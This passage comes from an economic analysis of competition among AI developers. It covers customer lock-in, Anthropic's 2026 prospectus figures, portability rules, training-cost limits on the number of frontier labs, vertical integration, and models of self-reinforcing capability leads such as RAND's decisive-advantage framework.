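If A could catch up in one month, the customer would stay with A even in the first row. So fast progress can keep customers from switching when developers overtake each other often enough. This may be one reason Demirer and colleagues saw so little movement between developers around individual launches.

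Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how a period of weaker models affects a lab's revenue. thezvi thinks Anthropic's growth slowed partly because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Revenue still rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This pattern is consistent with lock-in, but total spending on AI was rising so fast that the same thing could have happened even if customers were free to leave.

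### Where lock-in could come from in AI

Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways that products built on models could tie customers to a supplier, some already seen in older software and others new.

Stored data is the most familiar source of lock-in. A company using an AI assistant uploads documents, which the supplier indexes so that the model can search them. The assistant also builds a memory of past conversations, and employees write reusable instructions and tests for their own tasks. A rival's assistant starts with none of this, even if its model is just as good. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell products that accumulate such data, including ChatGPT's company knowledge feature and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. But the most valuable records usually sit in established enterprise software, where AI developers have little access to them. Lasn argues that a customer's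 software, instructions and data stay on its own computers, so it loses little by changing models. That argument applies better to a programmer using Claude Code than to an office whose assistant has a year of stored memory.

Agents that work inside a company could lock it in more tightly. An agent needs permissions and connections to other software, and over time it may learn things that nobody has written down, such as which manager has to approve an unusual order. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur think may be the first major AI product designed to act like a worker instead of a tool. They warn that a digital worker embedded in every team could become one that "effectively cannot be fired", because the company would lose what it knows.

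Investors want this lock-in to happen. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic has to become so integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. There are early signs of this integration. Among customers that brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the previous year, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications rose from about 30 percent at the end of 2025 to more than 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also rents customers the software environment their agents run in, at eight cents per hour of activity, and customers who leave have to rebuild that environment elsewhere.

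Open standards work against lock-in. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives software a common way to offer tools and data to AI systems, so a company that connects its databases through the protocol doesn't have to rebuild every connection to use another model. Narayanan and Kapur think that if standards like this keep the layer that coordinates agents thin and easy to replace, its value may go to customers and to the firms that install agents for them. However, a standard for connections doesn't transfer what an agent has learned.

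Contracts are a simpler barrier to switching. If a company has prepaid $1 million for tokens and used half of them, leaving costs it $500,000, even if the technical work of switching takes only an afternoon. Developers already offer committed-spending agreements, but so far these cover little of Anthropic's business. In the first nine months of 2026, usage charges made up 79 percent of its revenue. At the end of September, it had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Accounting rules allow companies to leave short contracts out of this figure, so the total may be higher. Anthropic itself had committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power. Large customers can also refuse restrictive terms, and Narayanan and Kapur note that antitrust regulators can easily spot lock-in when it is written into a contract.

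Bundling makes rivals look expensive. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365 and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so a firm already paying for either may feel that AI costs nothing extra. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per person per month, plus usage charges. For a firm with 5,000 employees, the seats alone come to $1.2 million a year. Microsoft and Google can also add AI when a customer renews an existing contract, while a separate developer has to persuade the customer to create a new budget. OpenAI and Anthropic can't copy this strategy, which is partly meant to shut them out.

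A better product can still overcome a rival's superior distribution. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm CB Insights that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together hold more than 70 percent of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. Cursor came from a startup, and Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025. But programmers often choose their own tools and notice quickly when one is better, while office workers are more likely to use whatever their employer has already installed.

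Staff habits could also make it harder for customers to change suppliers. People who learn the quirks of one supplier's agents can't use all of that skill with another's. They may also forget how to do the work unaided, as Narayanan and Kapur point out. Forgetting ties a company to AI in general but leaves it free to change suppliers, so it protects the industry more than any one developer. They draw a comparison with Excel and customer-record software, but it is still unclear how strong the effect is for AI. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, so much of what people learn from using one should carry over to the next.

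Some users become attached to a model's manner. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought it back. This is the clearest visible case of attachment that has little to do with data or contracts, and older software offers no close parallel. But the attachment was to one model, and developers replace their models every few months, so a user who loses a favorite has less reason to stay with the company that removed it.

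Trust may be a more durable source of lock-in. Clients find it hard to judge a strategy memo or legal advice even after receiving it, so they tend to rely on the adviser's reputation. Economists call such services *credence goods*. Narayanan and Kapur suggest, more speculatively, that AI used for writing and judgment could become one, and that buyers would then stay with a trusted supplier even though switching was almost free. Better ways of measuring the quality of this work would weaken the effect.

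### Retention in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the filing shows net revenue retention of about 900 percent, the figure in it that looks most like evidence of lock-in. Net revenue retention compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent earlier, normally a year before, so 900 percent means the group is spending nine times as much. In June, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies for investors, had conservatively estimated the figure at 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170 percent.

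Net revenue retention measures growth in spending, and customers can spend more without being locked in. Suppose ten companies each spent $100 last year. Six have since left for a rival, and the other four now spend $2,250 each. Spending has gone from $1,000 to $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900 percent even though most of the customers left. This example is extreme, and there is no sign that Anthropic lost customers on that scale. But a few very large accounts can dominate the figure, and OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) hints at this when it reminds readers to look at medians instead of averages. *Gross retention*, which ignores increases in spending and so cannot exceed 100 percent, would be a much better guide to how many customers leave.

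The figure is better evidence that winning customers early increases later revenue. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months. If net revenue retention covers all customers and the same periods, roughly 70 percent of the latest year's revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. A developer that missed those customers in 2025 would have missed most of the growth too, whether or not anything prevented those customers from leaving.

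Anthropic also warns of the opposite danger in its prospectus. According to the Tribune, it says customers might spend less, move to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones if the extra ability of advanced models isn't worth the cost. Elsewhere the company warns that differences between advanced models may narrow. It also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Such warnings are routine in a prospectus, but these are consistent with Anthropic earning most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

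OnlyCFO contrasts this with ordinary software, where a company can earn money from the same product for years. Customers who change models twice a year have little attachment to any one model. They could still be tied to Anthropic, because they keep their stored data, agents and contracts when they move from one Claude model to the next. The prospectus figures don't show whether customers stay for this reason or only because each new Claude is good enough.

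### Low prices now, locked-in customers later

Princeton's Mihir Kshirsagar thinks lock-in will come mainly through coalitions of cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own Gemini models. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that these coalitions offer low prices and plenty of capacity while businesses are choosing suppliers, then rely on integration and long contracts to keep those businesses once the bills arrive.

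*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* also argues that accounting practices help coalitions afford the early discount. It estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, because they wear out and because newer chips do the same work far more cheaply. Yet the companies that own them spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. A $30,000 chip spread over six years adds $5,000 a year to reported costs. If it lasts only three years, the true cost is $10,000 a year, so reported profit is $5,000 a year too high until the chip has to be replaced. The paper calls this a "capital subsidy" and expects it to help coalitions raise money and price aggressively for about three years. It expects the real costs to become visible by the fourth or fifth year, when customers are already locked in.

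When the telecom boom collapsed in 2001, new companies could buy unused fiber cheaply and use it to compete for decades. Chips that last three years would not give new companies that chance, so even after a crash, customers might stay with the same few companies that won them during the boom.

The account describes three possible futures. In the first, more computing power keeps producing better models, so the companies with the most of it keep an advantage in quality. In the second, which it presents as the most likely, progress levels off and switching is hard, so the coalitions keep their customers even when a competitor has a better product. In the third, progress levels off but switching is easy, so the subsidy distorts prices for a while and then fades.

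That judgment depended on the view, in October 2025, that model capabilities were already leveling off. They have instead kept rising quickly, and large improvements break lock-in. The account could still prove right later, but customers have remained free to choose for longer than it predicted.

The subsidy is also weaker than its name suggests, because slower depreciation raises reported profits but doesn't pay for chips. The coalition has already spent the $30,000, and every discount reduces the cash it gets back. Slower depreciation helps only if it leads investors to provide more money, or cheaper money, than they would if they understood the true costs. The estimate of how soon chips physically fail comes from one anonymous Google architect. Older chips also keep earning money when computing power is scarce. Anthropic paid about $5 billion for expensive short-term computing power in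 the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that buyers were not selective.

The evidence on whether AI is sold below cost is mixed. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as still partly subsidized and expects public shareholders to end the subsidy. Some subscriptions probably do cost more to serve than they bring in, but Anthropic as a whole doesn't appear to be selling below cost. It made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter. OnlyCFO calculates that its gross margin for the first half of the year would have been about 55 percent even if half of its research spending counted as a cost of supply. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included about $2 billion in charges for matching donations.

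It is also unclear whether a coalition's developer would be the one to benefit from lock-in. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which belong to three different coalitions in this account. Google Cloud offers both Claude and Gemini, so a business can be locked in to Google Cloud and still choose between the two. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google and calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. The cloud companies also learn what Anthropic charges while competing with it.

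*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* relies heavily on a comparison with web search. People can change search engines with one click but rarely do, and the US government's antitrust case against Google showed how much being the default was worth. The paper argues that if lock-in is that strong when switching is easy, it should be even stronger for businesses that have spent months integrating AI. However, people who search the web pay nothing and have little reason to compare search engines, unlike the roughly 250 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September.

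### Developers that compete with their own customers

When a developer sells only model access, switching costs may tie users to another company's product instead of the developer's model. A programmer who uses Cursor, an independent coding tool, gets used to Cursor and stores settings there. Cursor can then change the underlying model while the programmer stays. Anthropic gained a direct relationship with programmers by launching Claude Code, but it also began competing with Cursor, one of its best customers.

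In an article that Brookings discusses, Kshirsagar argued that developers need income from applications to justify their spending on data centers. He warned that this makes them rivals of the companies building on their models. A developer might cut off a competing customer, or give that customer slower service or later access to new models than the developer's own products get.

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or service without approval. Read broadly, this could cover almost any coding, legal or financial tool that overlaps with one of Anthropic's own. Brookings says all the major developers have policies that let them disconnect competing applications, but the Google and OpenAI terms it quotes forbid only the development of competing models.

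Anthropic has used this power several times. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding startup, when OpenAI was about to buy it. In August it cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Each case involved a rival frontier developer or a company one was about to buy. None is a clear case of Anthropic cutting off an independent company because its application had become too successful, which would be harder to defend than refusing to help a competitor test or improve its models. Windsurf comes closest, because Anthropic was trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers at the time.

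Exclusion works only if the customer has no alternative. When Brookings published its analysis in March 2026, OpenAI and Google had coding models about as good as Anthropic's, and Chinese open-weight models offered a cheaper alternative to all three. Customers have since used these alternatives even without being cut off. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that business with Claude for Legal. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

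A developer that moves into applications thus risks losing the customers best equipped to leave, but gains users who may be harder for rivals to win over. The trade looks better for the developer as its own applications grow, and worse if every such move sends business to a rival. However, OpenAI and Google are also entering these markets and may soon compete with the same customers.

Brookings supports a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. It would let Anthropic sell coding tools as long as it also supplied Cursor on fair terms. The rule would be hard to enforce when computing power is scarce, because slow service for a rival could be deliberate or the result of a shortage. Regulators would also have to decide whether a company that uses Claude to train its own model is similar to one that only sells an application. Existing US law offers little help, since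 even a monopolist can often refuse to deal with a competitor, and Brookings doesn't expect Congress to act soon.

### Portability and interoperability rules

A *portability* rule would require suppliers to let customers take their data to a rival in a usable form. An *interoperability* rule would require products from different suppliers to work together, for example by letting a company's agents run on any developer's model. Narayanan and Kapur want regulators to consider both early, along with rules that make switching costs visible to buyers. Lock-in is much harder to undo once companies have built their work around one supplier. They also say that the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have concentrated on chips, cloud services and models, while lock-in is more likely to form in the products built on top of these.

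In the two-year example, making it easier to switch doesn't lower the total price the customer pays. If a rule cuts the switching cost from $30 to $10, the second-year price falls from $130 to $110. But the customer is now worth only $10 to the winner, so the first-year price rises from $70 to $90 and the total stays at $200. Where developers compete hard for new customers, portability removes the early discount along with the later markup.

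Portability, which lowers switching costs, helps customers more when a better service appears. Suppose B's service becomes worth $25 more than A's in the second year and both charge the same price. A's customer stays if switching costs $30, but if it costs $10 the customer moves to B and is $15 better off. Portability may also lower prices overall if only a few rich companies can afford the early losses, because it shrinks the first-year discount and so makes it easier for others to compete. The case for portability is strongest if *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* is right about who can fund that discount.

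A portability rule also has to specify what customers can take with them. Documents and chat histories are easy to copy. Memory saved by one assistant may be less useful to a rival's model, and instructions that a team refined for one model may work badly on the next. A customer that has adapted a closed model with its own examples can take the examples but not the model, so it has to adapt the new model from scratch. No rule can transfer staff habits or an attachment to a model's personality.

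Easier switching would also give developers less reason to invest in individual customers. Some now send engineers to redesign a customer's work around AI. If the customer could take the finished system to a cheaper rival the next day, the developer would probably charge for the engineers in advance, and smaller customers might not be able to pay. Standards written too early could also lock in a design for agents that developers would otherwise have abandoned within a year. Moving a company's entire memory between suppliers also gives thieves another chance to steal it.

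Large buyers can already demand portability before they sign a contract, so portability rules would most help smaller firms, which lack that bargaining power. Requiring suppliers to export documents, instructions and agent settings would cost much less than requiring every agent to run on every model, and it would leave developers free to change their designs. With such a requirement, customers could leave a developer sooner after a rival's release, but they could return just as easily when the developer caught up, so it would lose business faster but for less time.

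## Training costs and the number of developers a market can support

A developer can win back lost customers only if it can still afford to train a competitive model. This is harder for a developer with few customers because it has to recover the cost of training from fewer sales. These economies of scale give the largest seller an advantage even when all the models are equally good and customers can switch freely.

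A market is a *natural monopoly* when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more, and every rival that trained a similar model for the same tasks would repeat that expense. A single producer would avoid the duplication but could charge monopoly prices.

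OpenAI was clearly ahead when the two economists wrote their earlier work. By November 2024, when they published *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices were so low that the market looked close to Bertrand competition. A market can therefore have many producers even when a single producer could supply it at the lowest cost.

### How many developers can cover their costs

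A simple way to estimate how many developers a market can support is to assume *Cournot competition*, in which sellers choose how much to supply and the price then adjusts until customers buy all of it. This is less intense than Bertrand competition because no seller can take the whole market with a small price cut.

Suppose customers spend a total of *S* a year whatever the price, and *N* identical developers share the market equally. A developer that supplies an extra unit receives the price *P* for it but loses *P*/*N* because the extra supply lowers the price of everything else it sells. It keeps expanding until *P* − *P*/*N* equals marginal cost. Its margin is therefore 1/*N* of its revenue, or half with two developers and a quarter with four. Each developer's revenue is *S*/*N*, so it earns *S*/*N*² before paying for training. If training costs each developer *F* a year, the market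 can support about √(*S*/*F*) developers. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) takes this formula from the economist John Sutton.

With *S* at $400 million and *F* at $25 million, the formula gives four developers:

| Developers | Sales of each ($ million) | Margin | Profit before training | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 | 33% | 44 | 19 |
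| 4 | 100 | 25% | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 20% | 16 | −9 |

If the market grows fourfold and training costs stay the same, it can support eight developers. Fourfold growth only doubles the number because each new seller also reduces everyone's margin. If training costs rise sixteenfold over the same period, to $400 million, the market can support only two developers. Each sells $800 million of access at a 50 percent margin and spends all of the profit on training. Total training costs rise from a quarter of the industry's sales to half.

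The number of developers a market can support also depends on how hard they compete on price. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) reviews a wide range of entry models and finds that tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. In the extreme case, Bertrand competition, two sellers would earn nothing to cover their training costs, so only one can survive. Symeonidis found the same relationship in British manufacturing, where stronger price competition led to more concentrated industries. A price war among AI developers is therefore poor evidence that the market will stay competitive, because it may drive some of them out.

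General-purpose models also bring *economies of scope*, which are savings from making several products together. Suppose a coding model and a legal model would each cost $20 million to train, but a general model that does both jobs costs $25 million. The general developer saves $15 million and can sell to both groups of customers. Vipra and Korinek expect these savings to be very large, because adapting a trained model to a new field costs far less than training one from scratch. Economies of scope expand the market for general developers and leave less of it for specialists.

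### Why a growing market may not bring in new developers

Developers choose how much to spend on training, but the example treats that cost as fixed by the technology. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton showed why this choice changes the result. He called such spending an *endogenous sunk cost* because firms choose the amount and cannot recover it if they leave the market.

Suppose four developers share the $400 million market, and one of them could spend an extra $30 million on a better model that would raise its share from 25 to 35 percent. At a 25 percent margin, the extra $40 million of sales would bring only $10 million of profit, so the developer wouldn't spend the money. In a market of $1.6 billion, the same improvement would bring $160 million of sales and $40 million of profit, so it would. The other three would then have to spend the extra $30 million as well or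 lose customers. Once all four have spent it, each is back at 25 percent, and its training cost has risen from $25 million to $55 million. The larger market now has room for five developers instead of eight, and further rounds of spending could reduce that to two.

In Ford and Stern's numerical model, new firms enter as the market grows, until it is large enough for competition on quality to be profitable. At that point the market supports just over three firms. Their equations imply that this number then falls toward about 2.6 as the market grows further. Customers still benefit, because quality rises faster than price. This is a reason not to treat a small number of developers as proof of harm, although the model leaves out lock-in.

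Sutton based his argument on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Symeonidis's British data fit it too. Larger markets were less concentrated in most industries, but that relationship did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research.

The film industry, which has economies of scale like those in AI, is a closer comparison. In the 1900s, European companies at times supplied half of the American market. Bakker, an economic historian, argues that the rapid growth of that market then caused production spending to escalate. By 1920 European films had almost vanished from the United States, and eight companies went on to dominate the international business. The European companies were profitable overall, but they couldn't join the escalation and couldn't catch up after the First World War. The war probably did some of the damage. Still, the case suggests that even in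 an ordinary industry, a company that misses one round of spending can lose its place for decades.

The market could shrink to two or three developers in this way even if AI never became transformative and their models were only useful office tools.

### The frontier in 2026

*Concentrating Intelligence* describes the number of developers that a market of a given size can support as "shrinking fast", but adds that the market is growing too, and that either training costs or the market could grow faster. So far the two seem to have grown at similar rates. The paper puts the market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annual revenue of about $43 billion, 14 times as much, according to Epoch AI figures in Mreža's *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom*. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled each year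 over the long run, a pace that would have raised it about 17-fold in the same two and a half years. If it did, √(*S*/*F*) barely changed. The comparison is rough because the two revenue figures cover different sets of companies and the tripling is an average from earlier years.

The number of developers at the frontier hasn't fallen since 2023 either. OpenAI led alone that year. In November 2024, four developers were close together at the top of a leaderboard based on users' votes, where the first-placed model would beat the fourth only about 58 percent of the time. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main frontier providers. The 16 developers counted in 2024 are a misleading starting point, because they had outperformed a model that was already 20 months old.

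xAI is the clearest case of successful entry. It reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which *Concentrating Intelligence* interprets as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could get in. Other companies gave up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection under a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. *Concentrating Intelligence* suggests that the rising cost of staying in the race was an important reason. Meta has continued but slipped back. In September 2026, its Muse agent ran on models a step below the frontier.

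Current spending is harder to put into the formula. OpenAI has pledged $1.4 trillion for data centers, according to *AI is ripe for disruption, too*, an opinion piece in News India Times. That money covers many years, and only part of it is a fixed cost, because much of the computing power will serve customers. The article's estimate that OpenAI will lose $14 billion in 2026 is more useful. If OpenAI's sales at least cover the cost of serving its users, its fixed costs are at least $14 billion a year. A market with three such developers would need total sales of at least nine times that, or $126 billion a year, for all three to break even.

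Sales were far below that level in early 2026, but by the third quarter Anthropic's annualized sales alone were about $68 billion. The market may soon be large enough to support three developers at 2026 costs, but by then their costs will probably have risen again. Until sales catch up, investors are funding more developers than the product market can support.

Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition just behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and chips and engineers are easier to find. Later evidence supports this. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models offer 90 percent of flagship models' capability at a sixth of the cost. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50 per million output tokens, with Meta's Muse Spark, which costs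 $4.25. It also cites Ramp data showing that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53 to 45 percent during August 2026, though that share has gone up and down before.

Cheap models reduce the number of frontier developers that can survive, because *S* includes only what customers will spend on frontier models. The $1.6 billion market that supports two developers with training costs of $400 million each would support only one if cheaper models won half of those sales. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheaper models, which offsets some of the loss. Even so, Kharazian blames competition from other US models for weakening both companies' growth prospects.

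### Developers that don't have to break even

The formula assumes that every developer has to pay for training out of its AI sales, but Google can pay from search profits and Meta from advertising. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, had less than 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, so it wasn't relying on sales to keep competing.

A developer with a rich parent company can force out one that lacks such backing. Suppose a third developer enters the $1.6 billion market that supports two. Each sells about $533 million of access at a 33 percent margin, earning $178 million against a training cost of $400 million, so each loses $222 million a year. If one developer's parent keeps covering its losses, one of the other two has to leave or find investors who will do the same. The parent might have good reasons to keep paying that are unrelated to the return on AI itself, such as protecting its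 search business.

Government money has a less direct effect. *Concentrating Intelligence* describes a $47.5 billion Chinese fund for semiconductor manufacturing and more than $50 billion of US support for it under the CHIPS and Science Act. Cheaper or more plentiful chips reduce costs for every developer that can buy them, but they don't guarantee that any one developer will survive.

### Vertical integration

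A company is *vertically integrated* when it owns its suppliers or the businesses that sell its products. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) contrasts Google with Anthropic. Google runs its own cloud, designs its own AI chips, trains Gemini and can distribute it through Search and Android. Anthropic trains models and builds applications but largely depends on other companies for computing power and distribution.

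Integration lowers costs by removing a markup. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 on the computing power for a million tokens and charges an outside developer $3. The developer loses money at any price below $3, while an integrated rival can charge $2.50 and still make 50 cents. Chan and colleagues think Google may have this kind of advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that lower prices from integration are good for customers and aren't anticompetitive in themselves.

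An integrated company could use its position against rivals that depend on it. Corrigan notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and could overcharge independent developers or copy their products. A cloud company can also demand favorable terms when it invests in a developer. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, it became OpenAI's only cloud provider and gained a right to 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until the investment was repaid, then 49 percent.

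So far, the integrated companies have supplied their competitors. Anthropic uses Google's chips and in 2026 signed a deal for computing power from SpaceX, although both suppliers own rival developers. Each supplier earns money when Anthropic grows, and Anthropic can turn to the other if one raises its price. These protections would be weaker during a severe shortage, when a supplier might keep its chips for its own models.

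### What AI shares with browsers and platforms

A market *tips* when one company's lead attracts still more customers, until rivals can no longer compete, as happened with many digital platforms. *Concentrating Intelligence* describes a common pattern in which a first success attracts many rivals, they all lose money for years, and the one or two that survive then earn monopoly profits. The losses at today's AI developers fit the early part of that pattern. Whether one or two of them end up with monopoly profits depends on how many of the same causes are present in AI.

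| Cause of tipping | Earlier digital markets | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed cost, cheap copies | Almost no cost to serve another user | High training cost, but every request uses computing power |
| Network effects | Strong on many platforms | Weak |
| Data from users | Improves matching, for example of buyers and sellers | Helps training, but isn't the main source of better models |
| User habit | Most people used one browser | Some people use several AI apps |
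| Control of distribution | Windows came with Internet Explorer | Google and Microsoft add AI to existing products |

The cost of serving users makes size less of an advantage for AI developers than it was for browser makers. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $2. A developer that sells 500 trillion tokens a year has an average cost of $4 per million, a third higher than the $3 of a developer that sells twice as many. If serving were free, as it almost is for a browser, the smaller developer's average cost would be double its rival's.

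User data could still cause tipping if it improved models fast enough. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the industry becomes a natural monopoly once the benefit from new data is large enough relative to how fast old data loses value, and that newer training methods push it past that point. But one of those methods is training on synthetic data, which is generated by models, and for that a developer needs computing power far more than customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* also cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from extra data than leading firms if its value falls off quickly enough.

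Chan and colleagues expect AI to become an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, partly because so many people use several AI products. The data they cite from an app-tracking company offers limited support for this, since only one in five AI users used more than one app. The argument is stronger for businesses, which more often use several products.

A market leader can lose to a rival with better distribution, as Netscape did in browsers. Netscape had three-quarters of internet users within four months of launching its browser in December 1994. Microsoft beat it with a slightly inferior product by including Internet Explorer free with Windows, and AOL agreed to buy Netscape in 1998. An AI developer would find this strategy harder to copy because every free user uses computing power, but Google has the profits to try. Microsoft later lost its own lead to Google, which launched Chrome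 in 2008 and overtook Internet Explorer by about 2012. Google was helped by a faster product and by a search business that meant it never had to charge for a browser.

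## When a capability lead feeds itself

The models of price, switching and training costs all allow a developer that falls behind to catch up. If it can raise enough money, it can hire researchers, rent chips and train a better model, much as xAI did. This works because a follower's money buys roughly the same research as the leader's. That would no longer be true if the best AI researcher in the world were the leading developer's own model. Rivals couldn't use it, and each improvement it made to itself would make it better at producing the next. This is the strongest reason to think that ordinary models of competition don't describe the capability contest.

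### Three loops

A lead can feed itself through research, use or money.

In the *research loop*, a developer uses its model to write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. This produces a better model, which does the same work faster. A maker of machine tools can also use its own tools to build better ones, but people still have to design the new tools, whereas the research loop could in principle run without people.

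In the *deployment loop*, a developer improves its model by learning from how customers use it, and the improved model attracts more use. Aircraft factories learn similarly and need fewer hours to build each successive plane. Narayanan and Kapur describe the AI version as much discussed but not yet realized, because companies have been nervous about letting developers train on their data or on records of their agents' work. But one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the loop.

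In the *hardware loop*, revenue pays for chips. More chips let a developer serve more customers and train stronger models, which bring in more revenue. Successful companies in any industry reinvest like this, and the loop doesn't shut out a rival that can get money elsewhere.

Customers can interrupt the deployment and hardware loops by leaving, since both depend on sales. They have much less power over the research loop, which needs only the model, chips to run it on, and someone, such as an investor, to pay for the chips.

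### Keeping the best model inside the company

Customers can switch only to models that somebody sells. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research and sells an older one, even a customer with accounts at every supplier can't use the best one. Rival developers can't use it to speed up their own work either.

Scarce computing power gives a developer another reason to hold a model back. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million a day by using its chips to serve a new model to customers. Using them all for research for 30 days would cost $300 million in lost sales. If the research brings the next model forward by a month, and a month's head start is worth $200 million, the developer should sell access to the new model. But if the next model also saves a month on each of the two that follow it, the total gain is $600 million, and the developer should keep the new model to itself.

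Developers already use models internally before releasing them. In a chart of how much code its engineers write, Anthropic marks when staff gained access to its Mythos Preview model separately from when it released the model. A delay between the two isn't necessarily strategic, since a developer also needs time to test a model for safety.

Money limits how long a developer can withhold its new models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If it had withheld every new model for half a year, it would have been selling older models that most of its customers had already replaced. Investors or a rich parent company could cover the lost sales for a time, or the developer could sell a weaker version of the new model. Still, a hidden lead of a few months is much easier to sustain than one of several years.

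### Decisive advantage, from Bostrom to RAND

The best-known term for an unbeatable lead is *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the definition RAND quotes, it is a lead in technology and other resources that would allow "complete world domination". The usual route to it is a capability gap that grows too wide for anyone to close. Skeptics reply that technology tends to improve continuously, which gives rivals time to invest and imitate.

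Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even if progress were gradual. For example, suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI then speeds up research until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month delay leaves the leader four times as capable. The follower can keep the capability gap from growing only if copying speeds up as much as research does.

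In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, gave a more economic version of the argument. He suggested that a difference in growth rates could be enough for dominance, because one economy would eventually become far larger than the others. The difference has to be very large. RAND calculates that for two equal economies to end up a hundredfold apart after 20 years, one must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

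RAND's concept of *decisive economic advantage* belongs to this line of thought. It concerns when a lead keeps growing by itself and does not cover military or political power.

### RAND's model of the gap

Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model, published in February 2026, around a leader and a follower that both have AI able to do any human job. It tracks three gaps between them:

- the technology gap, *x*, which is how much better the leader's AI is
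- the deployment gap, *z*, which is how much more widely the leader uses AI
- the hardware gap, *h*, which is how much more computing capacity the leader has

Each gap is a logarithm, so a gap of zero means equality. If the leader's AI is twice as good as its rival's and the gap then doubles, it becomes four times as good.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage. After this fades, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern technology and deployment:

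- yearly change in *x* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*
- yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

In the first equation, β is the strength of learning from deployment, and λ<sub>x</sub> (lambda-x) is the effect of the technology gap on itself. λ<sub>x</sub> is negative if the follower catches up through imitation and its own research, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh this. In the second equation, ρ (rho) measures how strongly better technology increases deployment, and λ<sub>z</sub> is negative because followers adopt AI too.

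Suppose λ<sub>x</sub> is also negative, so there is no self-reinforcing research. A technology gap of 1 increases the deployment gap until new deployment balances the follower's catch-up, at *z* = ρ/|λ<sub>z</sub>|. That much deployment adds βρ/|λ<sub>z</sub>| a year to the technology gap through learning, while catch-up removes |λ<sub>x</sub>|. The gap grows if learning adds more than catch-up removes, which happens when

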